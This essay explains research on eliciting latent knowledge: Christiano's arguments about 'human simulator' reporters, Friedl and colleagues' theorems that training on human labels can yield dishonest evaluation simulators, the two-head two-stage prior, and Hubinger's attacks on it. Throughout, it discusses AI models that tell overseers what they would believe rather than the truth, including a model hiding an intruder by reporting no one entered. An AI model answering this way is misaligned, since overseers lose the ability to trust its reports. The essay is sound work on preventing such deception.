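If the human simulator is easy to learn because the world model contains people, developers might try to keep people out of it. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an earlier essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), favours research on systems that avoid modelling humans, though it acknowledges that this seems difficult. Christiano's *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021) considers the idea as a solution to this particular problem. "Instrumental policy" is his name for the human simulator.

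A model with no information about humans would have no human model to reuse, so the argument from simplicity would no longer apply. In practice, some information gets into the data, because tools, buildings and documents all reveal something about how their makers think and which concepts come naturally to them. A model could use these clues to predict answers, and the result might lie somewhere between the two answerers. Nearly all of a language model's data is human writing, so it is full of this information.

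In the notation of *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a human simulator needs the human's distribution $P$ over what might have happened and her function $O$ from events to observations. Christiano argues that the training question-and-answer pairs contain enough information to infer the human's world model. After enough clips where people see a diamond on the screen and answer "present", a model can learn to forecast the footage and interpret it as they would, even if it started out knowing nothing about people.

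Developers could try to enforce the ignorance with an adversary, a second network that tries to extract facts about humans from the model's internal state while the model is trained to prevent it. In a discussion below Christiano's post, a commenter explained why this is hard to set up. The adversary must not know the facts in advance, or it could state them without extracting them from the model. If the secret were a random number, developers could draw a new one for each training run, but they can't rerun training in worlds where humans are different. They could instead limit the adversary's time or computing power, but then the model might learn the facts and store them in a form that the adversary can't decode.

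Christiano's broader objection is that the safety of such a system would depend on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from it while it gets better at working things out. He preferred methods that still work when the model understands both people and its own training, and would return to hiding information only if those methods proved unworkable.

### Truth and honesty in a causal diagram

Nobody can calculate these description lengths for a real network, so none of the arguments above settles what a given training run will produce. The 2026 proof by Friedl and colleagues instead concerns what developers can guarantee when they don't know which answerer their training is more likely to produce.

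The proof uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Chance nodes stand for facts about the world, decision nodes for the agent's choices and utility nodes for its reward. In the running example, a human engineer checks an agent's verdicts on pieces of code. Whether the code works is a chance node $Y$, the agent's verdict is a decision node $D$, and the engineer's own verdict is another chance node $E$. The utility node $U$ equals 1 if $D$ matches $E$ and 0 otherwise. The agent sees only the variables with arrows into $D$, whose values are written $\mathbf{pa}^D$.

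Friedl and colleagues use one diagram, $\mathcal{M}^*$, for the world as it is and another, $\mathcal{M}^A$, for the world as the agent believes it to be. An answer $D = y$ is truthful if $Y = y$. It is honest if, given what the agent sees, it thinks no other value of $Y$ is likelier:

$$y \in \arg\max_{v}\; \Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = v \mid \mathbf{pa}^D)$$

Their example of the difference is a football referee who relies on linesmen to tell him whether a player is offside. If his linesmen are right 99% of the time and he repeats one of their mistakes, his call is honest but false. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes they have taken bribes, so he overrules a correct report. His call is also honest and false, but the fault lies in his model of the world.

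Under the definition, an honest answer is the predictor's best guess, not its degree of belief. If the predictor thought there was a 40% chance that the diamond had been stolen, its honest answer would be "present", although the vault's owner would surely want to know the probability.

Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which honesty and truthfulness coincide. The agent must be in a position to guess $Y$ correctly, which means that what it observes is enough to identify the true value. It must also be capable enough. Friedl and colleagues measure capability by regret, the expected reward that an agent loses compared with the best possible policy, and require it to stay below a bound $\delta$ however the environment changes. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt implies that such an agent's model of the world must be nearly correct, and from this it follows that

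$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) = \Pr_{\mathcal{M}^*}(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) + O(\delta)$$

where $O(\delta)$ is an error that shrinks in proportion to $\delta$. Since the observations identify the true value, its real probability is 1. Once the error is below one half, the agent gives the true value more than half of its own probability, so its best guess is correct.

For such agents, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones. But developers can only reward true answers about facts they can check, so the argument must also account for the evaluator.

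### When the evaluator makes mistakes, and when she doesn't

Theorem 5.1 covers training data with learnable mistakes. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, for some situation in training, the agent's observations point to one answer as the likeliest truth and to another as the likeliest verdict:

$$\arg\max_y \Pr(E = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \ne \arg\max_y \Pr(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D)$$

In that case, every agent that performs optimally in training is dishonest. The proof is that training rewards the agent for matching $E$, so its best policy is to give the evaluator's most likely verdict, which differs from a capable agent's own estimate of the most likely truth. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator need not be human.

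Suppose 200 of the training programs contain a certain bug and the engineer passes 160 of them. An agent that recognises the bug earns a reward 80% of the time by answering "correct" and only 20% of the time by answering "incorrect". If the engineer had passed only 60 of the 200, "incorrect" would earn the reward 70% of the time, so the agent would still do best by answering honestly. Occasional mistakes by the engineer therefore do no harm under this reward. However, developers often train networks to assign probabilities to labels, and a network trained that way also benefits from learning the 30% error rate.

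The proof shows dishonesty only on the training questions where the mistakes occur. An agent that copied the engineer's verdict on this one bug and answered honestly about everything else would get the same training score as a full evaluation simulator.

Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training. Suppose the engineer judges 10,000 simple programs and gets every one right. An honest agent, which reports whether the code works, and an evaluation simulator, which predicts her verdict, both score 10,000 out of 10,000. When they then receive a program with a failure too subtle for her to detect, the honest agent answers "incorrect" and the evaluation simulator answers "correct".

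To state this generally, let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of conditions that training covers. Let $U$ now be a reward for giving the most likely value of $Y$, and $\tilde{U}$ a reward for matching $E$. The theorem assumes that the evaluator is always right within $\mathcal{S}$ and wrong somewhere outside it. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that perform optimally on $\mathcal{S}$, so for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. The proof has four steps.

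1. The evaluator is always right within $\mathcal{S}$, so the same policies are optimal there for $U$ and for $\tilde{U}$.
2. Take an agent with a correct model of the world that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ under all conditions. By step 1, it is also optimal for $U$ within $\mathcal{S}$.
3. The training strategy is indifferent between such agents, so it may produce this one.
4. Outside $\mathcal{S}$, where the evaluator goes wrong, this agent gives her answer although it knows better.

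More labels don't change the result unless they cover every condition under which the evaluator would go wrong. Harder programs and more careful engineers can shrink the gap between $\mathcal{S}$ and the rest of the world, but the proof still holds if even one such condition is left uncovered.

### What the proof assumes and what it leaves open

The result depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, which is that training may produce any agent with a perfect score. A human simulator has a perfect score, so training may produce one. Friedl and colleagues contribute definitions precise enough to show that such an agent exists and is fully competent. The theorem does not give the probability that training will produce a human simulator. It would hold even if developers had good but inconclusive reasons to expect honesty. It would not apply if they knew that their training favoured the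 honest agent, even if all their feedback concerned behaviour.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. This removes the ontology mismatch that made the intended answerer complex in Christiano's argument. It also makes the theorem stronger in one respect, because the theorem shows that human answers fail to single out honesty even when no translation is needed. But the theorem doesn't cover a predictor that has no variable for the diamond, and it isn't clear what the definition of honesty would require of such a predictor.

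The questions can only be about a variable's value, such as whether the code works, and not about causal structure, such as what makes it fail. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 hold for almost all diagrams with a single decision where the answer affects the reward only directly, not through other variables. Labelled recordings meet this condition, but a vault whose owner cancels a plan when she hears "gone" may not, because the answer then helps determine whether the diamond stays.

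Economists have ways to make people reveal what they know, but these don't get around the theorem. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to him. But the auctioneer must then hand over the object, while the vault's owner wants honest answers in cases where she can't check them and no reward follows. She therefore needs training that shapes how the system behaves in those cases.

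One way around this problem is to look inside the system. Two agents that give identical answers throughout training may compute them differently, and a training strategy that can detect the difference could favor one of them. Friedl and colleagues suggest getting some of the feedback from interpretability methods, which try to work out what a network's internal states represent.

Developers could also make training favor the intended answerer. One suggestion in ARC's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, since the human simulator's answers vary only with the footage. But a reporter whose answers varied for reasons unrelated to the diamond could get the same reward. In May 2021, Christiano proposed changing the prior so that the intended answerer could offset its extra bits by reducing the number of bits needed to specify the human model.

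## Learning the human model and the honest answerer together (May 2021)

A predictor that contains both a human model and an intended answerer specifies human language twice. A predictor that uses the human simulator specifies it only once, because the simulator takes language from the human model, along with people's mistakes. Christiano wanted instead to specify language in the intended answerer first, then use it to shorten the description of the human model.

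For instance, the intended answerer might contain a rule for when the sentence "the diamond is in the vault" is true. The predictor can then use this rule to model the vault's owner, adding only that she usually applies it correctly and the cases where she doesn't. Without the rule, the predictor has to model from scratch when she says those words.

The human model and the answerer could save these bits most directly by sharing code. If the predictor represents the owner as neurons and connections, though, there may be no code for them to share. Her brain learned to use language roughly correctly, so a predictor could in principle specify correct usage first and then simulate how she learned it. But Christiano noted that simulating a person's learning might take far more computation than the rest of training. His proposal therefore specifies the human model and the answerer separately, and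 saves bits by requiring them to agree.

### Two heads and two draws

The proposal puts two heads on one world model, an intended head for the intended answerer and a simulator head for the human simulator. Developers also collect questions on which they believe the two heads should give the same answers.

The prior then draws the model's parameters in two stages.

1. The first stage draws both heads and part of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions.
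2. The second stage draws the rest of the world model, including the human model. If the heads disagree on any of the collected questions, it throws this second draw away and tries again, keeping everything from the first stage.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* describes the first stage as leaving a "human-sized hole" in the world model, which the second stage fills. In the vault example, the first stage might supply the hatch, the camera and the recording, but not the owner. The second stage then proposes possible owners. Most of them give nonsensical answers, and the procedure keeps only an owner who correctly says "present" or "gone" in the clear cases.

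One of Christiano's readers asked why the first stage needs any of the world model, since it could draw just the heads. A likely reason is that the intended head translates from the world model, so its rule for "diamond" must refer to particular variables there, and it helps if those variables already exist.

The two stages only define a prior. Learning means finding the parameters that most probably produced the training data under that prior, rather than redrawing the network until it works. An ordinary simplicity prior could in principle use the same shortcut, through a program that contains only the first stage and an instruction to fill in the rest so that the heads agree. But such a program would have to solve a huge search problem every time it ran. Christiano moves the search into training, so the finished model runs at normal speed.

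### Counting the bits

Let $N$ be the number of bits in the world model, which Christiano sets at a trillion. With his figures of 1,000 bits for the human simulator and 10,000 for the intended answerer, the bit counts are as follows.

| What the model contains | Bits for the heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 0 | $N + 1{,}000$ |
| Intended answerer | 10,000 | 0 | $N + 10{,}000$ |
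| Both, under an ordinary prior | 11,000 | 0 | $N + 11{,}000$ |
| Both, under the two-stage prior | 11,000 | 10,000 | $N + 1{,}000$ |

In the last row, the first stage takes $N/2 + 11{,}000$ bits if it includes half the world model. The second stage would take another $N/2$, but the agreement condition reduces this to $N/2 - 10{,}000$.

The number of bits saved depends on how rarely the heads agree by chance. If only one in a thousand second-stage draws passes the test, knowing that a draw has passed saves about ten bits. The first stage contains no information about how people answer, so the share of draws that pass is the share of randomly drawn human models that use language correctly on the collected questions. If the questions are varied enough, nearly all of those models also use language correctly on other questions.

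Christiano estimates this share by comparing a random human model with a random draw of the intended head, which gives the correct rules for using words with probability $2^{-10{,}000}$. A random human model also has some rules for using words. If they are equally likely to be correct, the share is also $2^{-10{,}000}$, and agreement saves 10,000 bits.

A reader thought the saving should be only 9,000 bits, the difference between the two heads. Christiano replied that the 1,000 bits are the length of an instruction to look up what the human says, and are unrelated to how often a random human would say the right thing.

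The comparison is less secure, because random worlds may produce competent speakers more often than random sets of rules do. As an extreme case, Christiano imagines a world model that runs physics from the Big Bang until language-users evolve. Such a model might produce people who talk sensibly much more often than once in $2^{10{,}000}$ draws. If the share were $2^{-6{,}000}$, for example, agreement would save 6,000 bits and the pair would take $N + 5{,}000$ bits, 4,000 more than the human simulator. Christiano thought amplification could handle such cases, but he did not work this out.

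### A small example with 64 human models

The saving comes from redrawing the second stage while keeping the first. Adam Scherlis, who had found the algorithm confusing, later restated it without neural networks. Let $a$ be what the first stage draws and $b$ what the second stage draws, with $p(a,b)$ their probability under the ordinary prior. Let $G$ be the agreement condition, and $p(G \mid a)$ the probability that a random second-stage draw satisfies it, given $a$. The two-stage procedure gives each pair that satisfies $G$ the probability

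$$p_G(a,b) = \frac{p(a,b)}{p(G \mid a)}$$

and gives all other pairs zero. Dividing by a small $p(G \mid a)$ makes a pair much more probable, so the procedure favours first stages that rarely pass the test.

As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose the world model lacks only a human model, for which there are 64 equally likely candidates. The simulator head takes 2 bits and the intended head takes 4. Using the simulator for both heads takes 2 bits, because the second copy adds no bits. Using one head of each kind, an honest pair, takes 6 bits. Two copies of the simulator agree whatever the human model is, since both look up the same person's answer, but the honest pair agrees for only 4 of the 64 human models.

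| | Simulator for both heads | Honest pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the first stage | $2^{-2}$ | $2^{-6}$ |
| Probability together with the correct human model | $2^{-2} \times 2^{-6} = 2^{-8}$ | $2^{-6} \times 2^{-6} = 2^{-12}$ |
| Probability of agreement, $p(G \mid a)$ | $1$ | $4/64 = 2^{-4}$ |
| Probability after the two-stage procedure | $2^{-8}$ | $2^{-12}/2^{-4} = 2^{-8}$ |

Suppose the procedure is run 4,096 times. On average, the first stage will draw the simulator for both heads in 1,024 runs and the honest pair in 64. The 1,024 simulator runs spread evenly over the 64 human models, so 16 of them have the correct one. Of the 64 honest runs, one has the correct human model, three have other models that pass the test, and 60 fail. The procedure keeps the heads in those 60 runs and redraws the human model until the heads agree. All 64 honest runs then spread evenly over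 the four models that pass, so 16 have the correct one, the same number as for the simulator. If the procedure dropped the 60 failed runs, only one honest run would have the correct model.

The three other models that pass describe people who answer the collected questions correctly but differ from real people in other ways. The rest of the training data, which includes footage of people, has to rule them out. It also has to rule out 63 of the 64 human models when both heads are simulators.

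One reader compared this to opening a door. You learn almost nothing about what someone was carrying by knowing they got through a push door. But if the door was locked, they probably had the key, so you need fewer further facts to describe them.

Scherlis also describes using the same trick more generally to find the second-simplest solution to a problem. A simplicity prior normally returns only the simplest. If the model contains two solutions and a remaining part that both depend on, two copies of the simplest solution always agree, so they gain nothing. Two different solutions agree only if the remaining part is exactly right, so they gain a lot. Scherlis wondered what the second-simplest way to recognise a dog would be. The method returns both solutions without indicating which is which, as it does with the human model and the honest answerer.

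### Why agreement can produce only a tie

In the toy case, the honest pair only ties with the human simulator. Christiano thought this was the best the first step could do. One way to make the heads agree is to repeat the intended head's rules in the second stage, as the rules by which people answer. This takes about as many bits as the intended head did. In the toy case the rules take 4 bits, so about $2^{-4}$ of the human models, or 4 in 64, must pass. With the larger figures, the share can't fall much below $2^{-10{,}000}$. Agreement therefore saves at most about 10,000 bits, which leaves the simulator head's 1,000 bits.

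Developers could forbid the second stage from changing either head, but this wouldn't raise the limit. Christiano expected gradient descent to get around this restriction, for example by building the intended head's rules into the world model as part of the world it describes.

The honest pair can also end up less probable than the simulator. If 8 of the 64 human models passed instead of 4, the pair's final probability would be $2^{-9}$, half that of the simulator. Scherlis cautioned that some other set of parameters might gain even more from the condition than the honest pair does, and Hubinger developed this possibility into a series of attacks.

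### The objective for a neural network

Gradient descent does not draw anything at random, and one reader objected that it is hard to see how gradient descent could "spend" bits at all. Because it can only move through nearby settings of the parameters, Christiano's version for neural networks replaces bits with distances.

Let $\theta_0$ be the network's parameters before training. The first stage draws parameters $\theta_1$ near $\theta_0$, and the second draws $\theta_2$ near $\theta_1$, with a preference for agreement:

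$$p(\theta_1) \propto e^{-\|\theta_1-\theta_0\|^2}, \qquad p(\theta_2 \mid \theta_1) \propto e^{-\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|^2 - \lambda C(\theta_2)}$$

Both $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are complete sets of parameters; $\theta_1$ is like a rough draft of the network, and $\theta_2$ is the finished version. $C$ is the average difference between the two heads' answers on the collected questions. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly disagreement counts. It should be large, and is finite only to keep the function smooth enough for gradient descent.

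Training then looks for the $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ that maximise

$$L(\theta_2) - \|\theta_1-\theta_0\|^2 - \|\theta_2-\theta_1\|^2 - \lambda C(\theta_2) - \log \int e^{-\|\theta_2'-\theta_1\|^2 - \lambda C(\theta_2')}\, d\theta_2'$$

The terms do the following.

- $L(\theta_2)$ is the log-probability that the first head gives to the training answers, so it measures how well the network fits the data.
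- $\|\theta_1-\theta_0\|^2$ is the cost of the first stage. A squared distance corresponds to a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior centred on the starting point, with a width that developers have to choose.
- $\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|^2$ is the cost of the second stage.
- $\lambda C(\theta_2)$ penalises disagreement between the heads.
- The integral adds up all the second-stage networks $\theta_2'$ that the prior could have drawn, and counts those whose heads disagree for very little. It plays the part of $p(G \mid a)$ in Scherlis's formula. If few networks satisfy the condition, the integral is small and subtracting its logarithm gives a large credit.

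Without the integral, the objective would be the usual one for fitting a network plus a penalty for disagreement, and it would not reward the honest pair for satisfying a demanding condition.

Some invented numbers show how the credit adds up. Suppose agreement depends on 2,000 parameters of the human model, and moving one of them by $x$ from its value in $\theta_1$ adds $x^2$ to $C$. If $\lambda$ is 1,023, that parameter contributes this factor to the integral:

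$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x^2 - 1023x^2}\,dx = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}}{32}$$

Without the condition, the factor would be $\sqrt{\pi}$. The condition makes it 32 times smaller, which is worth 5 bits per parameter, or 10,000 bits for all 2,000 parameters. If both heads are simulators, $C$ is zero for every setting of the human model, so the condition does not shrink the integral and gives no credit.

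The squared distances fit the bit count poorly, as Christiano acknowledged. If a parameter has to move a total distance $d$, moving it all in one stage gives a penalty of $d^2$, while moving it half the way in each stage gives $d^2/4 + d^2/4 = d^2/2$. The total penalty is therefore smallest when every change is split equally between the stages, whereas the bit count depends on being able to put the heads entirely into the first stage and the human model entirely into the second. A penalty on the plain distance, $|d|$, would give the same total however the change was divided between the stages. Christiano didn't particularly believe that this exact objective would work, but he wanted to pursue the general approach.

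### Training both stages at once

The integral is also the hard part to compute. Differentiating the objective with respect to $\theta_1$ gives

$$2\big(\theta_2 - \bar{\theta}_2'\big) - 2\big(\theta_1 - \theta_0\big)$$

where $\bar{\theta}_2'$ is the average network that the second stage would draw from $\theta_1$ without seeing the training answers. The first bracket compares the network that fits the data with the average one that the prior and the agreement condition produce by themselves. If these are the same, there is nothing to gain by changing $\theta_1$, apart from moving it back towards $\theta_0$. But finding $\bar{\theta}_2'$ takes a separate round of training, and developers would have to repeat it every time $\theta_1$ changed.

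Christiano hoped to avoid these nested loops. A small change in $\theta_1$ should change the best $\theta_2'$ only slightly, so training could alternate between small steps on each without starting over. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) rely on the same assumption. In a GAN, one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Developers don't retrain the discriminator from scratch after each change to the first network, because the best discriminator for the new version is close to the old one.

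He also suggested a cheaper approximation. Ordinary gradient descent updates $\theta_2$, and at each step a second update changes $\theta_1$ to minimise

$$C(\text{new } \theta_2) - C(\text{old } \theta_2)$$

This favours first stages in which the heads start far apart and move closer together as the network learns about the world. For example, the heads might at first disagree about clear footage of a diamond because the human model is still poor. As the network learns what people really say, the simulator head's answers should move towards the intended head's. If the intended head had the wrong rules, learning about people would not bring the heads together in this way.

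This approximation counts the bits saved at each training step, so it depends only on networks close to the path training takes and doesn't require integrating over every possible network. This made Christiano considerably more confident that some fast method exists.

Gradient descent could make the two heads agree by simplifying the modeled world. If the world model came to represent a vault that nobody ever robs, "present" would be the right answer to every question and both heads could easily give it. To prevent this, Christiano would treat the intended head's answers as fixed when computing the gradient of $C$, a technique called a stop-gradient. Training to reduce disagreement then changes only what the simulated people say, not what happens in the modeled world.

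A reader doubted that this was necessary, because a network with an oversimplified world would fit the training answers badly and $L$ would penalise it. That is true, but with a very large $\lambda$ the penalty for disagreement can outweigh a large improvement in fit. Christiano thought the algorithm looked much more likely to work with the stop-gradient, though he was uneasy about it. With part of the gradient missing, training no longer follows the full gradient of the objective above, so it is harder to reason about where it will end up. He also knew of no equivalent for the version that draws programs at random, which is the one the bit count describes.

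### Breaking the tie with a second labelling process

If the first step works, the honest pair and the human simulator are about equally probable. The developers also don't know which head of the pair is honest, since the two agree on all the collected questions. To choose between them, the developers need questions on which a human simulator gives an answer they know is wrong.

One reader summarised the idea by describing a much slower method. Developers train a model on easy questions, test it on harder ones where someone has caught the labellers' mistakes, and retrain it from scratch if it fails. A model that passes has probably learned to answer honestly, since it never trained on the hard questions. But if a run is $2^{9{,}000}$ times as likely to produce the human simulator as the honest answerer, the developers should expect to need about $2^{9{,}000}$ runs.

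Christiano's second step uses the same kind of hard questions in training, together with the two-stage prior. Developers label the data using a simple process and a complex one. In the simple process, a person says what is happening. In the complex process, developers gather whatever other evidence they can, such as more camera footage, answers from many people and traces from computer programs, and do their best to find the right answer, perhaps with AI assistants. For the vault, the simple process might involve asking the owner to look at the screen, while the complex process might also involve asking the guard who later examined the pedestal. Developers can also use the complex process to label imagined cases, if a generative model generates situations in which the owner would be fooled.

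This gives two datasets. The small one contains questions that the simple process answers correctly. The large one contains those questions plus perhaps 10% more, where the simple process makes a mistake and the complex process catches it. The heads have to agree only on the small dataset, which now defines $C$. The first head has to predict the answers in the large dataset, which defines $L$.

Each head could now learn to be the intended answerer, a simulator of the simple process or a simulator of the complex process, which makes nine possible pairs. Christiano puts the complexity of these three options at 10,000, 1,000 and 2,000 bits respectively.

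| First head | Second head | Bits for both heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended | Simple | 11,000 | 10,000 | $N + 1{,}000$ |
| Intended | Complex | 12,000 | 10,000 | $N + 2{,}000$ |
| Intended | Intended | 10,000 | 0 | $N + 10{,}000$ |
| Complex | Simple | at least 2,000 | hopefully under 1,000 | hopefully above $N + 1{,}000$ |
| Complex | Complex | 2,000 | 0 | $N + 2{,}000$ |
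| Complex | Intended | 12,000 | 10,000 | $N + 2{,}000$ |
| Simple | Any of the three | – | – | Doesn't fit the large dataset |

The simplest pair that fits the data has the intended answerer as its first head, so the developers know which head to use. It is 1,000 bits simpler than a simulator of the complex process.

Christiano saw this as a way to act on a common intuition. If you're worried that a model will conceal blackmail, you would naturally add training cases that involve blackmail and label them very carefully. The usual objection is that the model will learn to predict the careful labelling process, including its mistakes, and that developers can't supply examples of the mistakes that even this process makes. The two-head prior still allows this, but it makes a simulator of the careful process less probable than an honest model.

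He called the assumptions behind the table "somewhat-heroic". Besides the datasets being as described, the argument requires three things.

- Predicting the complex process must take more bits than predicting the simple one. Christiano was most hopeful about this if the complex process uses AI assistants as large as the model itself. A model can't easily simulate several copies of itself, so it would have to predict them in some cleverer way, for instance by working out the equilibrium of a game they play with one another. But predicting the simple process might call for similar tricks. If both simulators took 1,000 bits, the honest pair would be back to a tie.
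- The small dataset must be rich enough to recover all 10,000 bits of the intended answerer, even though it contains only questions that the simple process gets right.
- The two labelling processes must agree on the small dataset fairly often in a randomly drawn world, with a probability of at least $2^{-1{,}000}$. Otherwise the pair of simulators in the table's fourth row could save more than 1,000 bits and become the cheapest.

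It's hard to tell how demanding the last requirement is. Suppose the small dataset has 100,000 questions, and in a random world the two processes agree on each one with 99% probability. If the questions were independent, the processes would agree on all of them with probability about $2^{-1{,}450}$. The pair of simulators could then need as few as $N + 550$ bits and would beat the honest pair. The questions are not independent, though. If the complex process mostly repeats what the person in the room said, that one fact produces agreement on nearly all of them. Christiano thought this would usually be the case, but he considered the assumption risky too.

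### Labels that don't penalise honesty

Both steps assume that the intended answerer fits every label. If each mistaken label gives a simulator of the complex process the 6.6 bits calculated earlier, about 150 mistakes cancel the intended answerer's 1,000-bit advantage, however large the dataset is.

The third step keeps only those comparisons between answers where one is the obvious winner, which is Christiano's partial remedy for labelling errors. A reader asked whether the simple and complex labels in the small dataset have to match exactly or only in substance. Christiano thought they have to match exactly, because otherwise a simulator could gain by predicting the differences. He expected that keeping only the obvious comparisons would make them match.

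Leaving out doubtful comparisons also avoids some disputes about what honesty means. One reader argued that there is no "real" answer for the intended head to give, only answers that are useful for some purpose. Christiano countered with a model that reports "No one entered the datacenter" when someone entered, took control of the drives holding the surveillance logs and erased all trace of the visit. The reader replied that "no one" can reasonably mean "no one without permission". But that ambiguity doesn't arise if the visitor was an intruder, and developers can train on such clear cases without deciding what to say about authorised staff.

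The model can also help people find their own mistakes. A wrong label favours the simulator only when the model can foresee the mistake, so people can ask the model to explain it, provided that the model answers a wide enough range of questions. The explanation only has to be plausible enough for them to withhold judgment. This training would neither penalise nor reward a model for inventing elaborate but plausible stories about how people are mistaken, so Christiano relied on the first two steps to make honesty more likely.

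He also advised against collecting data while capable adversaries are trying to mislead the labellers. Some alignment plans have trouble following this advice because they need an AI system to protect people from manipulation, but the system works only if no manipulation is going to occur. In this approach, the data has to be sound only until the developers use the model. For the remaining errors, Christiano suggested combining the judgments of several models, or using amplification to make the labelling more reliable and harder to attack. He described these as hopes more than algorithms.

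## Why the saved complexity cannot be guaranteed (July 2021)

The two-stage prior makes the honest pair as probable as the human simulator only if no other set of parameters gains more from the same procedure. In July 2021 Evan Hubinger found several sets that gain more. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* presents the search for them as a game in which he plays both sides. As defender, he proposes a prior and a set of parameters that contains the intended answerer, and argues that this set is at least as probable as the human simulator. As attacker, he tries to find unintended parameters that are even more probable.

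The defender only needs a tie, because Christiano left the second labelling process to break it. Both sides consider only models that answer every training question correctly, and the attacker may make any reasonable assumption about how many bits things take. A successful attack therefore shows that the savings might not appear, not that a real training run would go wrong.

### Conditions other than agreement

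Hubinger rewrites the proposal with one answer head and one check head, which outputs true or false. The second stage redraws its parameters until the check head outputs true on every collected question. For the honest pair, the check head compares the intended answer with the simulated human's answer and outputs true if they match.

Two answer heads can reproduce any such check if the second repeats the first's answer when the check passes and gives a different answer when it fails. The prior is therefore the same as before, but this version makes it easier to see that the first stage determines what the check head computes, and nothing limits that head to comparing answers. Developers can't easily forbid other checks, because they only see the network's outputs. Scherlis later pointed out that a flexible enough network can always output nonsense when some condition fails.

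A first stage has to spend bits on stating its check, but not on satisfying it. The formula below is a reconstruction from Hubinger's pseudocode, as are the other formulas and procedures in this analysis. In the notation of the 64-model example, a first stage $a$ and a second stage $b$ that pass the check take

$$C(a) + C(b \mid a) - s(a), \qquad s(a) = -\log_2 p(G \mid a)$$

bits, where $G$ now means that the check passes. A check is worth having whenever it saves more bits than it takes to state. The honest pair's check needs the whole intended head, so the defender needs agreement to save about $C(f^+)$ bits.

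Hubinger estimates the saving as the length of the shortest second stage that passes, which is strictly an upper limit. If one passing draw takes $k$ bits, at least a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all draws pass, so the saving is at most $k$. In the 64-model example, each of the four human models that pass takes 6 bits, but agreement saves only 4. Christiano conjectured that the estimate is off by at most a constant factor, but Hubinger didn't find this very comforting without a proof or a value for the factor.

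### Dividing the parameters between the stages

The savings depend on the human model being in the second stage and both heads being in the first, and specifying this division may itself take bits. The human simulator doesn't need any particular division, and Hubinger leaves its second stage empty. If the division takes 300 bits, the honest pair is $2^{300}$ times less probable than the simulator. Hubinger calls this the bit-splitting problem. He lets the defender assume that the division takes almost no bits, but calls the assumption "quite suspect".

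One of his readers showed how much the division matters by considering a different one, in which the first stage fixes the world model and the second draws two separate heads until they give the same answers. Each way of answering then has to come up twice, so its probability is squared. With Christiano's figures, the simulator would go from $2^{9{,}000}$ to $2^{18{,}000}$ times as probable as the intended answerer. Hubinger agreed that this division has that effect, but his argument relies on there being other first stages, including one that contains both heads and everything in the world model except the people.

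Christiano's neural network objective makes the problem worse because it uses squared distances, which favour splitting every change equally between the stages. If the honest pair splits the human model this way, it saves less, because the half-finished human model in the first stage already contains some of the language that agreement is supposed to supply.

Hubinger suggested a penalty on plain distance, which would remove this pressure. He also suggested training a network that can grow, with each stage as large as it needs to be and a penalty proportional to its size. He thought this didn't seem too difficult. But the penalty that matters is implicit in gradient descent, and nobody knows whether it is linear.

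### A check for logical consistency

The world model in Hubinger's analysis is a set of logical statements, and most randomly drawn sets would contradict themselves, for example by implying both that the diamond is in the vault and that it isn't. A human simulator can leave the whole world model to the second stage and use its check head to test for contradictions. The test is short, and consistent world models may be very rare, so this may save far more bits than the test adds.

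The defender can use the same trick by having the honest pair's check head require both that the world model is consistent and that the intended head agrees with the simulated human. The honest pair then catches up again if the two savings add up, but not if they overlap, because its first stage still has to specify the intended head in full. Hubinger calls this the composition problem.

In the 64-model example, the simulator took 2 bits, the honest pair took 6, and both ended with probability $2^{-8}$. Now suppose another check takes 1 bit to state, and 16 of the 64 human models pass it, including the correct one.

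| First stage | Bits | Human models that pass | Final probability with the correct human model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator, no check | 2 | 64 | $2^{-8}$ |
| Honest pair, agreement only | 6 | 4 | $2^{-8}$ |
| Simulator with the other check | 3 | 16 | $2^{-7}$ |
| Honest pair with both checks, if independent | 7 | 1 | $2^{-7}$ |
| Honest pair with both checks, if all 4 that agree also pass the other check | 7 | 4 | $2^{-9}$ |

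The simulator uses 1 bit on the check and saves 2, so it becomes twice as probable as before. If the checks are independent, a quarter of the four human models that agree also pass the other check, which leaves only the correct one, and the honest pair ties with the simulator at $2^{-7}$. But if all four pass, the other check excludes no models that agreement hadn't already excluded. The honest pair then uses a bit without saving any and is four times less probable than the simulator. Without the other check it would stay at $2^{-8}$, which is still less probable than the simulator.

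Independence might be plausible for a check on how fast people walk, which has little to do with how they talk. It is less plausible for a check that people don't contradict themselves, because people who answer the questions correctly will usually pass that check too. Hubinger worries that logical consistency might by itself determine much of the language in the human model.

Christiano wanted the honest pair to get credit, through the shared human model, for knowing the language. But the credit depends only on how few second-stage draws pass a check and how few bits the check takes to state. Any property of the world model that takes few bits to state and is rare among random draws can therefore earn credit, not just correct use of language. An ordinary simplicity prior already exploits regularities that are easy to build in, such as a law of motion that applies everywhere. The two-stage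 prior also rewards properties that are easy to check but hard to construct, and there may be a great many of those.

Hubinger suggests fixing this by using many rounds of conditioning instead of one. The world model could then satisfy the consistency check in an early round, and a later round could specify the intended head using whatever consistency had already determined. Suppose this shortens the intended head in the last row of the table from 4 bits to 2. The heads and the check then take 5 bits, the human model takes 6, and the checks save 4, so the honest pair takes 7 bits, again the same as the simulator.

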